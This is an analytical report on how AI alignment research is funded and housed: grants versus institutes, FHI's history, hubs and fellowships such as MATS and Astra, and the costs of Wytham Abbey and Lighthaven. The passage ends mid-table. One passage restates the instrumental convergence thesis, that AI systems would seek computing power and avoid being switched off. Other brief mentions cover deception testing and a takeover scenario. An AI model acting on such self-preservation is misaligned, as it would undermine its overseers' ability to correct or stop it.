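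AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary by an association of nurse leaders, reports that 5,885 researchers won R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2025, down from 7,720 the year before. The success rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent for early-career researchers and from 27 to 20 per cent for established ones. Part of the reason was a new policy that made the NIH pay for several years of a grant at once, which left less money for other applicants. The policy protects winners from later cuts but reduces the NIH's flexibility.

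Some of the time spent on grant applications is useful, since researchers have to think through their plans to write a proposal. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2022) used a survey of scientists' time use and found that they behave as if writing applications had some scientific value in itself.

An institute funded by gifts, like the Santa Fe Institute, can spare its researchers most of this work, but somebody still has to raise the money unless the institute has a large endowment. A small grant-maker can reduce the work more cheaply by asking for only a page of text and answering quickly. Applying might then take two days instead of three weeks.

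### The NIH's own laboratories

The closest comparison between an institute and grants comes from the NIH, which in 2022 spent about $5 billion on its own laboratories and $39 billion on grants to universities and other institutions. Scientists in its laboratories don't apply for grants. Instead, outside experts review their past work, usually every four years. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,594 projects in these laboratories with 97,054 outside grants, all of which began between 2009 and 2019. The projects and grants together had produced 621,138 papers.

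Zheng and colleagues found that outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar than in-house laboratories, but later clinical studies cited the in-house laboratories' work more often. They calculated each project's cost to date per unit of output, allowing for papers that would appear after the funding ended. They adjusted for the topic and the lead scientist's earlier record and, as a check, matched each in-house project with the most similar outside grants.

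Studying patients more doesn't seem to explain the in-house scientists' results, because their longer projects were less focused on humans than the outside ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the NIH may hire scientists whose interests match its goals, though they did not test this. If they are right, an alignment institute might not produce more papers than the same money in grants would, but its work might be more useful to the people who build AI systems.

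Outside grants look cheap partly because universities pay some of the costs, including buildings, students' labour and start-up funding for new professors. The NIH only partly refunds these costs. When Zheng and colleagues raised the refunded costs by 30 per cent to allow for this, the outside grants' advantage in papers and citations shrank but did not disappear. Funders benefit from this subsidy, which is a good reason to support professors who already have a department. But many alignment researchers work on their own or at small nonprofits, and a grant to them has to cover office space as well as salary.

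The comparison is still an imperfect guide for a funder of an alignment institute. The NIH's laboratories are a huge organisation in an old field, and Zheng and colleagues left out papers funded jointly by in-house and outside scientists. An institute may help most with such papers, because it brings visitors and residents together.

### Institutes with an end date

Some newer institutes try to combine a physical site with the conditions that worked for the Hughes investigators. The Arc Institute, a biomedical nonprofit in California that opened in 2021, has core investigators with laboratories in its own building. In *Arc's Scientific Community*, Arc promises each of them a guaranteed budget for a group of up to 18 people. They have renewable eight-year terms and unrestricted money, and they can also hold posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco. According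 to Arc, it had nine core investigators by late 2025.

Arc also makes person grants. Its innovation investigators get $1 million over five years and keep their laboratories at their home universities, though they can use Arc's equipment and some of its space. Comparing their results with those of Arc's core investigators would not show what the building adds, because the two programmes fund different people and core investigators get far more money.

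The funder can set limits too. In March 2022 Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave Arc $24 million over eight years (*Arc Institute — General Support*). Arc can spend the money as it likes, but the foundation has promised nothing after 2030. Convergent Research, another American nonprofit, goes further. It sets up organisations that each do one ambitious piece of scientific work, funds them for five to seven years, and then stops. Each organisation then either closes or finds another way to continue.

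These institutes are too young for anyone to say whether they work better than grants. But they show that a funder doesn't have to choose between a three-year project and a post for life.

### What alignment researchers can apply for

Most of the money available to alignment researchers in 2025 and 2026 has come as project grants. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the institute and its partners, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Applicants could ask for £50,000 to £1 million, and some could also get computing time. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen sixty projects in eight countries.

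The field's largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety, in areas it had chosen. Grants ranged from money for computing to enough money to start a new organisation. Applicants began with a statement of no more than 300 words, which avoids much of the wasted time that von Hippel and von Hippel describe.

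The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs risky research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme pays mathematicians and computer scientists to work towards AI systems that can be proven safe. The researchers have a good deal of freedom in how they do this, but ARIA has more flexibility than they do because its programme director sets the goal and can change the plan.

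The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, usually tens of thousands of dollars. Most go to individuals, often as a salary for a few months or a year. They are the closest thing to a person grant that a newcomer to alignment can get, but they aren't enough to plan a career around.

AI companies also fund outside research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February 2026, and several companies run fellowships or let outside researchers use their models for free. A company can end such a programme whenever its priorities change. Applicants may also hesitate to propose work that would embarrass the company, even if nobody asks them to avoid it.

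Alignment has little funding that resembles a Hughes appointment. A researcher with an unusual idea can get money to try it for a year or two, but will have to persuade a funder again before there has been time to recover from early failures. A funder could support that person for five or more years without founding an institute.

### Does anyone pay for the shared space?

In Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal for donations for 2026, Oliver Habryka complained that new grant programmes for AI safety, such as ARIA's and those of the AI companies, "can only fund research directly, not any kind of research infrastructure". If he is right, the growth in alignment funding does little to fund hubs and venues, however useful researchers find them.

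He is mostly right about the programmes he names. Applicants have to propose a piece of research and the people who will do it, so an office that serves twenty organisations doesn't fit. But grants to universities usually include overheads that help pay for buildings, and the Alignment Project's computing time is a kind of infrastructure. ARIA's original plan also set aside £18 million for a single organisation to do much of its programme's machine-learning work, and that money would have paid for premises as well as staff.

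The claim does not hold for alignment funders in general. According to Lightcone's appeal, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, was matching part of what Lightcone raised from donors, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund had also helped it that year. Coefficient Giving, which has a team whose job is to bring people and knowledge into the field, used to support Lightcone. Eli Rose, who worked on those grants, explained that the foundation's main donor, Good Ventures, had decided to leave that area of work, so his team never reached a decision about further support. He personally thought Lightcone's forum had done a lot of good. The money therefore stopped because of a donor's wishes, not because of a rule against infrastructure. Good Ventures will pay for an institute in another field, as its gift to Arc shows.

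Habryka was asking for money, so he had a stake in the question, but his account shows how few funders a shared space can turn to. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, about half of the people who advise the Survival and Flourishing Fund have to step aside when it considers Lightcone, because they are friends with the staff. A researcher whom one programme rejects can apply to another, but if a hub loses its one or two large donors, everyone who works there may have to move.

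Programmes can also pay for shared space indirectly. Lighthaven gets most of its income from organisations that rent it for events, some of which pay with grant money. A funder who gives researchers or organisers a budget for rooms lets them decide whether a venue is worth its price. Such budgets probably work better for weekend workshops than for a place where people can stay on after an event ends.

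### The comparison nobody has made

No study has compared an institute with grants of equal total cost. Zheng and colleagues came closest, but universities subsidised the grants they studied. The co-location studies leave out the cost of bringing people together.

Suppose a funder has $10 million a year and each researcher costs $200,000. Grants would support 50 people. An institute that spent 30 per cent of the money on its building and administration would support 35, who would each have to achieve 43 per cent more than the people on grants for the institute to get as much from the money. If the people on grants each needed another $20,000 for a desk and someone to handle their accounts, the grants would support only 45, and the institute's researchers would need to achieve 29 per cent more. So the answer depends on whether the people on grants have a university that gives them an office.

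To test whether an institute can meet such a target, researchers would have to randomly offer some good applicants a place and the others a grant of equal cost. Both groups would need the same freedom and the same number of years, or the trial couldn't separate the effect of the building from the effect of the terms. The researchers would also have to follow people outside both groups, because an institute may help visitors or draw good colleagues away from places that needed them.

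Few institutes have enough places for this. With 20 people in each group, only a very large difference could be told apart from luck. Several institutes would have to run the same lottery for years, and directors who think choosing people is the most important part of their job are unlikely to agree.

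## What have alignment's own hubs and residencies produced?

Until someone runs such a lottery, funders have to learn from the places alignment researchers have already had. The closest to a full institute was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, which closed in 2024. Researchers now gather mostly in shared offices in Berkeley and London and on programmes that last a few months.

### Nineteen years in Oxford

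FHI began as a three-year project. James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers, funded a new Oxford school to study the century's largest problems. Bostrom received a small part of the money, which was enough for a few people, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. He wanted clever generalists who could work on questions that had no agreed method. One of his first hires was Anders Sandberg, who belonged to the same online group of enthusiasts for improving humans with technology.

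Sandberg (2024) recalls in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that it had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. He admits that his account is not unbiased. The researchers took on some work for the grant money, such as a European project on the ethics of improving people's mental abilities, and pursued their own questions alongside it. By 2016 Martin's school, the insurer Amlin and private donors had given about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year.

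Open Philanthropy later gave FHI much larger sums, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Sandberg often did not reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversation on the way.

But Bostrom wrote the institute's most influential book in the lean years. In 2009 he started a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own. While Bostrom was still writing, FHI also hired two technical researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

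Many newcomers to alignment still start with two of the group's arguments. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as getting computing power and avoiding being switched off, because these help with nearly every goal.

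The later funding let FHI hire more people and study more subjects. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team and is now the independent nonprofit GovAI. Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), which brought existential risk to a general audience. From 2018 a group of young researchers got two-year posts that let them choose their own topics. Several of FHI's staff went on to run other groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the first executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge, and Owain Evans now leads Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley.

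### Did FHI found a field?

FHI is the strongest candidate for an institute that founded AI alignment, but much of the key work had begun before it opened. Bostrom had published on how soon human-level AI might arrive in 1998 and on existential risk in 2002. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was five years old when FHI opened. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment to the writings of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Sandberg says that FHI "formalized" many discussions already under way among people who worried about AI. Those people mostly knew one another from the internet, so they would still have had a subject and a way to meet without FHI.

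Without Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the field would probably not have had *Superintelligence* in the form it took. Asya Bergal, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Marius Hobbhahn was given a copy in his first week at university in 2015. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The book took about five years of Bostrom's time, which a personal grant could have funded, and it is hard to say how much the study group added. Oxford's name must have helped too, since Sandberg remembers many people sneering at the subject.

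FHI can claim more credit for AI governance. Dafoe's team wrote the field's first research agenda there in 2018, and most of the field's early members worked in the same few rooms. FHI was the field's main home in 2017. Though the institute has since closed, several countries now have think tanks on the subject. But governments would have had to think about AI after ChatGPT anyway, so FHI's contribution was probably a head start of a few years and a set of trained people.

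FHI was more like the two bioethics institutes than the Institute for Advanced Study. A handful of salaried people, working in borrowed rooms without permanent posts, wrote the texts that others started from. In its first twenty months FHI also produced 40 journal papers, but many were on human enhancement, a topic it later mostly dropped, so its early papers were a poor guide to the field it would help build.

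### How a university closed it

FHI had plenty of money when it closed, but it had trouble with the philosophy faculty, which employed its staff. Hiring a senior person from any discipline other than philosophy was nearly impossible. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into its account. They joked about using that amount of work as a unit called "the Oxford".

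In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million was never spent. The next year FHI moved to a converted school that it shared with several nonprofits. The planners had designed the lunch room to get people from different organisations to mix, but by then the young researchers had begun to leave and FHI could not replace them. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 to escape its rules. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

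Sandberg gives FHI's side of the quarrel, though he accepts part of the blame. He thinks he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics, sent messages that other parts of the university misread, and kept an informal structure for too long as they grew. He also sees some good in FHI's closure, because an institute can outlive its purpose and go on using money that others need.

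Even a host as old as Oxford can withdraw its permission for an institute, as it did with FHI, and a large grant is no help if the host will not let anyone spend it. The founders of the Hastings Center were warned of this in 1969. But FHI in 2005 was a few people with strange interests and a small grant, and they might not have been taken seriously outside a university. GovAI gained credibility inside Oxford, then became independent once it had a reputation.

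One former member told Sandberg, much as Cotton-Barratt argued, that FHI had depended on rare people and that an administrator copying its structure would be acting like a cargo cult.

### The hubs that remain

The largest hub is Constellation, an independent nonprofit in Berkeley. It rents desks, serves shared meals and holds weekly seminars. It also runs a visiting fellowship of three to six months for people who already work on AI safety, a three-month residency for generalists that began in summer 2026, and an incubator for new organisations. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* mentions more than 300 weekly visitors, but its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* mentions more than 300 weekly visits, which about 60 people could make by coming in every weekday.

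The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) does a similar job in Britain. In 2024 it hosted weekly talks by Apollo Research and others, and some fellows from MATS, the largest training programme in the field, worked there. Other MATS fellows worked at FAR.Labs, a Berkeley hub run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Constellation now offers LISA as a second base for its own fellows who live in the UK.

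These hubs share a funder. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025, and she names MATS, Constellation, LISA and FAR.AI's events among its biggest grantees. If that team withdrew its support, several of the field's shared workplaces would be in difficulty at the same time.

### What a place on a programme costs

Stanford students started MATS while studying full time. It now matches about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors from AI companies and nonprofits, in Berkeley and London. In autumn 2026 MATS moved from two programmes a year to three. Fellows can apply to stay another six to twelve months with funding, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS has raised its stipend for the next cohort, starting in January 2027.

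Astra, Constellation's main fellowship, is smaller and longer. Fellows spend five months in Berkeley with a mentor and a research manager, and Constellation then helps them find a job or start an organisation.

| Programme | Length | Stipend per month | Computing per month | Both, for the whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | $8,000 | about $30,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to about $60,000 |
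| Constellation's Astra, 2026–27 | 5 months | $8,400 | up to $15,000 | up to $117,000 |

The table understates the costs because it omits staff, offices, and the housing, meals and travel that MATS pays for. Even so, computing makes up nearly two-thirds of what an Astra fellow can receive, and its share has been growing. MATS offered $12,000 of computing for twelve weeks in summer 2026, and a technical fellow this winter can spend more than that in a month. Researchers who train and test models would need this money wherever they lived, so these programmes are expensive mainly because of the kind of research, and only partly because people have to be in Berkeley.

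Two smaller organisations recruit from other sciences and are closer to the thematic programmes that mathematicians run. Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) pairs researchers from subjects such as physics, biology and the social sciences with alignment mentors for a few months. Iliad brings mathematicians together for conferences and short residencies on the theory of alignment. If the evidence from the Paris laboratories carries over, participants in these programmes should gain most from sharing a building.

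### Eighty per cent of what?

Over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, according to Constellation, but that figure doesn't show how many would be working in the field anyway. Constellation chose people who already wanted such a job, and applicants for the current round had to pass a coding test, work tests and an interview. Many of the people it selects could probably have impressed an employer directly.

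The missing number matters a great deal to a funder. Suppose that 80 of every 100 fellows end up in the field and that 65 of them would have done so without Astra. The fellowship has then added 15 people, and at $117,000 per fellow each of them has cost $780,000. If only 20 would have got there alone, it has added 60 people, at $195,000 each. Constellation's figure fits both cases equally well. (The sum leaves out any fellows who would have entered the field anyway but did better work, or started sooner, because of Astra.)

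Other programmes report almost the same figure. MATS had taken 446 fellows by early 2026, and about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. About 10 per cent have co-founded an organisation, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, also found that about 80 per cent were still in the field, though the analyst judged this by eye and called the result preliminary. More than 10 per cent went on to another fellowship.

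MATS is one of the nine, so these figures overlap. Still, programmes with different lengths, subjects and cities all have figures of about 80 per cent. The figures would probably vary more if the details of a residency made much difference to who stays in the field. The most likely explanation is that all the programmes pick committed people at a time when employers are hiring.

"Working in AI safety" is also a loose description. Many alumni join safety teams at companies racing to build more powerful systems, and people in the field disagree about whether that helps. A few leave safety work altogether. In a 2024 survey of its first four programmes, MATS found three graduates working on making AI more capable.

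MATS's working analysis of its own selection (MATS, 2026) is more cautious than its advertisements. It covers several years of applications and a 2025 survey of alumni. The survey was voluntary and successful alumni are more likely to reply, so MATS treats the results from the 123 respondents as an upper limit on what the programme achieves. Asked how it had helped them, 32 people named research skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together got more than twice as many mentions. Those three all help a person get a job, and some of that benefit comes at the expense of equally good applicants who don't have them.

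Measuring the programmes' real effect would require knowing what happened to the people they rejected. Some of them keep trying. Of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 569 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* FHI once rejected Ryan Kidd, who now helps to run MATS. He then joined MATS's pilot programme, sent the organisers a document on how to improve it, and got a job there. His case is ambiguous evidence, because he found another route into the field, but that route was also a residency.

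MATS is well placed to do the comparison properly. Language models screened the summer 2026 applications and scored those that remained. About 600 people reached the last stage, where mentors ranked the applicants and made about 120 offers. In two or three years, someone could compare the people just above the cutoff with those just below it. That would mostly mean looking up a few hundred people.

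### One programme's best result

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known work to come out of a hub. It describes in detail how AI systems might overtake people within a few years. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, through Astra, and say the scenario they began there became *AI 2027*. They later founded an organisation together. Lightcone Infrastructure counts more than 9 million views of the scenario and estimates that about 100 million people have read or watched something about it.

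By the four questions, this is a good result for Astra. The three men began the work there, and their organisation has outlasted the fellowship. The men might well have met anyway, because few people forecast AI for a living and most of them read the same forum. Nobody can say exactly how much credit each party deserves. Habryka gives about 30 per cent to Lightcone, which built the website, and the other 70 to the writers, which leaves nothing for Astra. The scenario was widely read, but that does not make it field-founding work, and Lightcone itself thinks the scenario's dates are too early.

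### What brought people into the field

Coefficient Giving ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 to learn whether its grants were changing people's careers. Each time it asked a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced them. They included staff of AI companies and nonprofits as well as promising beginners. In one question, they listed their four most important influences without prompting, so they could name a partner, a book or curiosity.

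Bergal reports the answers that 329 people gave in 2023. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and 12 per cent named the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Yudkowsky's writing came next, with 11 per cent. Places to work came much further down. Nine people named FHI and six named MATS. Fifteen named Lightcone, but twelve of them did so because of the LessWrong forum. Constellation does not appear among the common answers.

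Twelve people named Bostrom's writing and twelve named Ord's, while nine named FHI, where both men worked for most of their careers. An institute can reach far more people through its books than through its offices. In a survey like this one, the writer gets the credit, and the answers can't show whether he would have written the book somewhere else.

There are good reasons not to count the survey against hubs. Constellation and MATS were only a few years old in 2023, and many respondents had chosen their careers before either existed. A hub also mostly serves people already in the field, so few of them would be likely to say it had brought them in. Bergal's team was also rating its own grantees, and it surveyed only people who had entered the field or were about to, which left out those who attended the same university groups but chose other careers.

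Bergal also collected career stories, and in most of them a residency comes late. People typically read something, joined a student group, went to a short workshop, and only then moved to Berkeley for some months. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for Coefficient Giving, met a researcher at a small retreat who offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp. He had expected to be in the Bay Area for three days and stayed for six weeks. That led to an internship and then to his current employer. In Bergal's experience, programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, but writing has to be very good to do so. She thinks meeting people at the same stage makes changing careers feel like a real option.

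For a funder who wants more people in alignment, then, the cheap early steps seem to bring in most of the recruits. The survey provides much less evidence on whether a hub helps people do better research once they arrive.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone ran its own hub, the Lightcone Offices, in a WeWork building in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023. It opened three weeks after staff decided to create it, and 500 to 600 people used it at some point. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000 and contractors $5,000. With staff time, the total was about $1.4 million a year. Ben Pace, who ran the hub with Habryka, thought they had paid about one and a half times the rent they needed to, partly because they wanted to be able to leave at two months' notice. By that estimate, they overpaid by about $280,000 a year.

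The offices closed mainly because of doubts about their effects, not for lack of money. In messages that Lightcone published in 2023, Habryka wrote that they were only worth running if the people in them were broadly doing good, and that he no longer trusted this. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, had just collapsed in a fraud. Habryka also feared that people worried about AI had helped to start the companies now racing to build it, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made chatbots good enough to sell. If so, making everyone in the field more productive could make the world less safe.

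Pace's complaints were more practical and bear more directly on whether hubs work. He found an office hard to experiment with, because its managers have promised people desks and then have to stay out of their way. He saw few new projects between people without a long history together. He also thought his team had chosen badly, since some MATS fellows stayed for two and a half months when a four-day workshop would have shown which of them were worth a longer investment. He would have preferred something like a permanent festival of workshops and retreats, with a small office for independent researchers.

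Pace's point about new projects is the most damaging one, but the offices were open for only twenty months, and in Paris neighbouring laboratories took at least two years to start publishing together. Before the offices closed, Pace also interviewed the heads of the three organisations based there and 13 other users, and heard of benefits he had not known about.

Comments on *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices* support the same conclusion. One commenter, who had been there as a MATS fellow, felt they had learned about alignment more than three times as fast as before, when they had nobody nearby to talk to. Another understood that the organisations based there had raised money for a new office from the same funders within a few weeks. Those organisations evidently wanted to keep working near other people, but they didn't need Lightcone to arrange it.

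Lightcone was already renovating the hotel that became its venue, Lighthaven. It later said that it had regretted its choice of community but not the idea of meeting in person.

### One city and one circle of friends

Habryka also worried about Berkeley itself. Several alignment researchers had told him that they thought more clearly after leaving the city or keeping their distance from its social life, though he wasn't sure their work had improved. He blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and vague rules, which made people feel they had to hold certain opinions to be thought sensible. He felt this pressure himself and gave in to it by keeping interesting but awkward people out of the Lightcone Offices. He later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

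Transformer, an online magazine about AI, makes a broader version of the argument. Funders and researchers work in the same few buildings in the Bay Area and London, and many of them also live together or date each other, so a few ideas can come to dominate the field without enough scrutiny. The magazine's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for it came from Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers close to them. University researchers who study language complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering methods that were already known in their field. The magazine gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which belongs to the circle it is criticising.

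The mentors at Astra show how tight that circle is. Constellation listed 34 strategy and governance mentors for the cohort that began in January 2026, and 13 of them worked for Coefficient Giving, which also funds Constellation. For the next cohort, Constellation encouraged applicants to give a reference from its own network if they could. Grant-makers know the field well, and a reference from someone you trust is informative. But a young researcher who thinks the funder's priorities are wrong may hesitate to say so to a mentor who works there.

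Closeness also has advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Anyone can read forum posts, which get detailed replies within days. The disadvantage shows in one reason alignment researchers gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, for not publishing in the usual places: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

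Hubs are probably only partly to blame. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco and Google DeepMind is in London, so researchers would gather in those cities even without shared offices. Most of them had also read the same forum before they moved. But a hub's managers do control who gets in. The managers of the Lightcone Offices deliberately welcomed the first person from a new country or organisation, even when they weren't excited about that person's work. This brought in people from more places, but nearly all of them belonged to the same movement.

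## What do buildings cost, and what do they lock a funder into?

Lightcone could leave its rented offices at two months' notice. In 2022, people worried about AI also paid for two large properties that were much harder to leave. One was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that its owner sold three and a half years later for 40 per cent of the purchase price. The other was a hotel in Berkeley, now Lighthaven, which earns nearly enough to cover its costs but carries $20 million of debt.

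### The manor house near Oxford

Effective Ventures, a British charity that housed many of effective altruism's projects, bought Wytham Abbey in April 2022 for about £14.9 million. The house has 27 bedrooms and 23 acres of grounds, and its oldest parts date from about 1500. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it as a place for conferences and retreats, modelled on centres that the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations support.

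FTX was then promising the field huge sums, and people expected to hold many more events. Hiring a private venue for each one took money and staff time. The planners calculated that owning the house would be between "moderately money-saving" and "mildly money-spending" compared with renting for events that would happen anyway. They couldn't get good data on how much people would use the house without trying it, so Open Philanthropy agreed in advance with Effective Ventures to ask for a sale if the venue proved not to be cost-effective.

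In 2023 the research group ACS held a private retreat there for AI alignment researchers and people who study active inference, a theory of how brains predict the world and act on it. The retreat's organiser thought it had attracted some of the best people from both groups and that being near Oxford had helped. But the house had been flats, and according to Savills, the selling agents, it got planning permission to operate as a residential conference centre only in July 2023. Nine months later the project's money ran out and the events stopped.

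Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, explained his reasons in a comment beneath Effective Ventures' announcement. He found that past events had been worth less to the foundation than the house cost to run, even ignoring the money tied up in the building. The events would comfortably have met the standard the foundation used before FTX collapsed. He expected costs to fall and the events to improve, so he thought the decision on future funding was much closer. But the number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited which groups the house suited, and its bad press might keep some organisations away. He ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations but not among the top three.

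Daniel thought Effective Ventures should not keep the house even if somebody else paid to run it, because the money tied up in it could pay for other projects or earn more elsewhere, and no likely donor would make up the difference.

The house had defenders. Someone Open Philanthropy had consulted thought the project was improving, and guessed that further funding might look unwise in 2026 but wise by the early 2030s. Another commenter, who knew the economics of large venues, predicted that the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss. He wanted to keep hosting events there until a buyer turned up, since buyers of such houses often wait six months to move in. He also suspected that the real motive was reputation.

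He was right about the price. Effective Ventures put the house on the market in May 2024 at £15 million. The listing record, *Wytham, Oxford, Oxfordshire, OX2 27 bed detached house for sale*, shows cuts to £12 million in April 2025 and £5.95 million in August. The house sold that November for about that much. Effective Ventures blamed the market for country estates and said that holding out for more would have meant speculating on property. But his advice to stay open made sense only if the events were worth more than they cost to run, and Daniel's main finding was that they weren't.

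The loss was £8.95 million over 43 months, or about £2.5 million a year. The house hosted events for at most two of those years, so each year of use cost about £4.5 million, excluding heating and staff. One commenter had assumed that owning such a house costs 5 per cent of its value a year, about $750,000, which is $37,500 per retreat at 20 retreats a year. Putting up 25 people in Oxford for four nights costs perhaps $20,000. At the same 20 retreats a year, the actual fall in value would have added £125,000 to the cost of each retreat.

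The agreement to sell gave Open Philanthropy a way out, but it could not guarantee a price. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports that Effective Ventures is winding down and moving its projects into separate organisations, so the house would have needed a new owner even if it had not been sold.

### The hotel in Berkeley

Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn for $16.5 million in November 2022, about a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn lent Lightcone $20 million, secured on the property, to cover the price and $3.5 million of building work. The work cost much more, partly because of water damage and mould. Including a property next door, Lightcone spent $7–8 million on top of the purchase price, some of it from grants.

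The loan is interest-only at 5 per cent, so Lightcone pays $1 million a year and still owes the full $20 million. In 2025 the site cost about $3.6 million, including that payment, and brought in $3.2 million. Donations to Lightcone Infrastructure covered the difference. About $300,000 of the costs were property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and with a refund the site would nearly have broken even. *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 study of whether Washington could support a similar venue, estimates the 2025 operating profit at about $850,000, a little less than the interest.

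Lighthaven has 30,000 square feet and, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, hosts more than 35 programmes and large events in a year. Lightcone runs a few of these itself. LessOnline, its festival for bloggers, drew more than 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. That November, 41 writers paid to stay for a month and publish something every day. Lightcone lost about $50,000 on their stay, mostly in rent it could have earned from somebody else.

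Lightcone often sets its prices by asking organisers the most they would pay before choosing another venue, then charging halfway between that amount and its estimate of the extra cost of hosting them. On average, organisers have valued the venue at about twice that extra cost. If an event costs Lightcone $10,000 to host and the organiser would pay $20,000, the price is $15,000, so the event is worth a third more to the organiser than Lightcone receives. Adding a third to $3.1 million of event income values the events at about $4.1 million, more than the $3.6 million the site cost.

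Organisers have no reason to exaggerate, since a higher answer means a higher bill. But the estimated value exceeds the cost only because Lightcone has a low-interest loan. *Lighthaven DC* assumes that a philanthropist lending for a similar project now would want 8 per cent. At that rate Lightcone would pay another $600,000 a year, bringing the site's cost to $4.2 million, slightly more than the estimated value.

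Lighthaven also lost its largest customer, MATS, which was moving its summer programme to a space of its own. MATS had rented the site for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue. Lightcone doesn't expect to fill all the gaps in 2026, but it expects to earn more in the long run because MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer.

In December 2025 Lightcone said it would begin selling the site unless it could raise about $1.4 million. By June 2026 its donation page showed $1,457,155, just over that amount but short of the $2 million it wanted for normal operations. *Lighthaven DC* reported that summer that Lightcone projected $3.5 million of revenue for the year, enough to cover the interest, though it had few bookings for the autumn. Lightcone entered the last months of 2026 without its biggest customer and still owed the whole loan.

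A forced sale could go nearly as badly as Wytham's. Lightcone guesses that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only about $15 million, because they would undo most of the improvements. That is $5 million less than the loan, and Tallinn would bear most of the loss.

Still, the hotel has done much better than the manor. It already had a hotel licence and a history of hosting events, so Lightcone needed no change of use. The hotel is also in the city where many of its customers live. Lightcone also rents to customers outside its own circle, which matters because an owner has to pay for the building even in weeks when it is empty.

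### When is owning cheaper than renting?

Owning a building is cheaper than renting one for T years only if

T × (rent − owner's running cost) > purchase price − resale value.

The left side is what an owner saves by not paying rent, and the right side is what the owner loses on the building. The running cost should include repairs, staff, tax, and the interest that the money tied up in the building could have earned elsewhere, even if a donor gave that money. The purchase price should include renovation, since the next buyer may not want purpose-built seminar rooms.

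Suppose an institute could rent the rooms it needs for $1.6 million a year. It could instead buy and renovate a building for $10 million and spend $1.1 million a year on it, of which $500,000 is interest. Owning then saves $500,000 a year. The time it takes to come out ahead depends on what the building will fetch:

| | Good resale | Resale like Wytham's |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and renovation | $10 million | $10 million |
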